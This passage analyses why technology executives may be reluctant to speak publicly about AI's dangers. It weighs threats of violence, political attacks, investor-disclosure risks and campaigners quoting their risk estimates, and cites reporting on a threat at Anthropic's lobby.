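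Executives may be more likely to stay silent for fear of violence than for fear of being quoted. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, describe a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby five days after the attack on Altman's home and said that a senior executive was "going to be killed". They report that threats have made technology executives reconsider how they talk about their products. Yet Amodei published his call for a slowdown two months later. Hubinger put the risk of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent under his own name, and his employer later filed a prospectus that mentions existential risk.

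Axios quotes Coxon's claim that executives voice more fear in private than in public. This is evidence of a gap between their public and private opinions, but Coxon does not say that the gap has grown or that campaigners caused it. Only a few company heads ever gave percentages, so a change by one or two of them could have almost any cause.

Executives also have reasons besides these campaigns to avoid speaking candidly about AI's dangers. Trump called the warnings a hoax, super PACs accuse Anthropic's sympathisers of helping it against its rivals, and Anthropic tells investors that its executives' statements could bring investigations. Campaigners can use Amodei's 25 per cent estimate against him but have much less to use against Zuckerberg, who has played down the danger, so an executive who compares the two might well decide to say nothing.

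Campaigners can reduce that cost by quoting people approvingly, as the organisers of the London march did with Hassabis's support for a pause.
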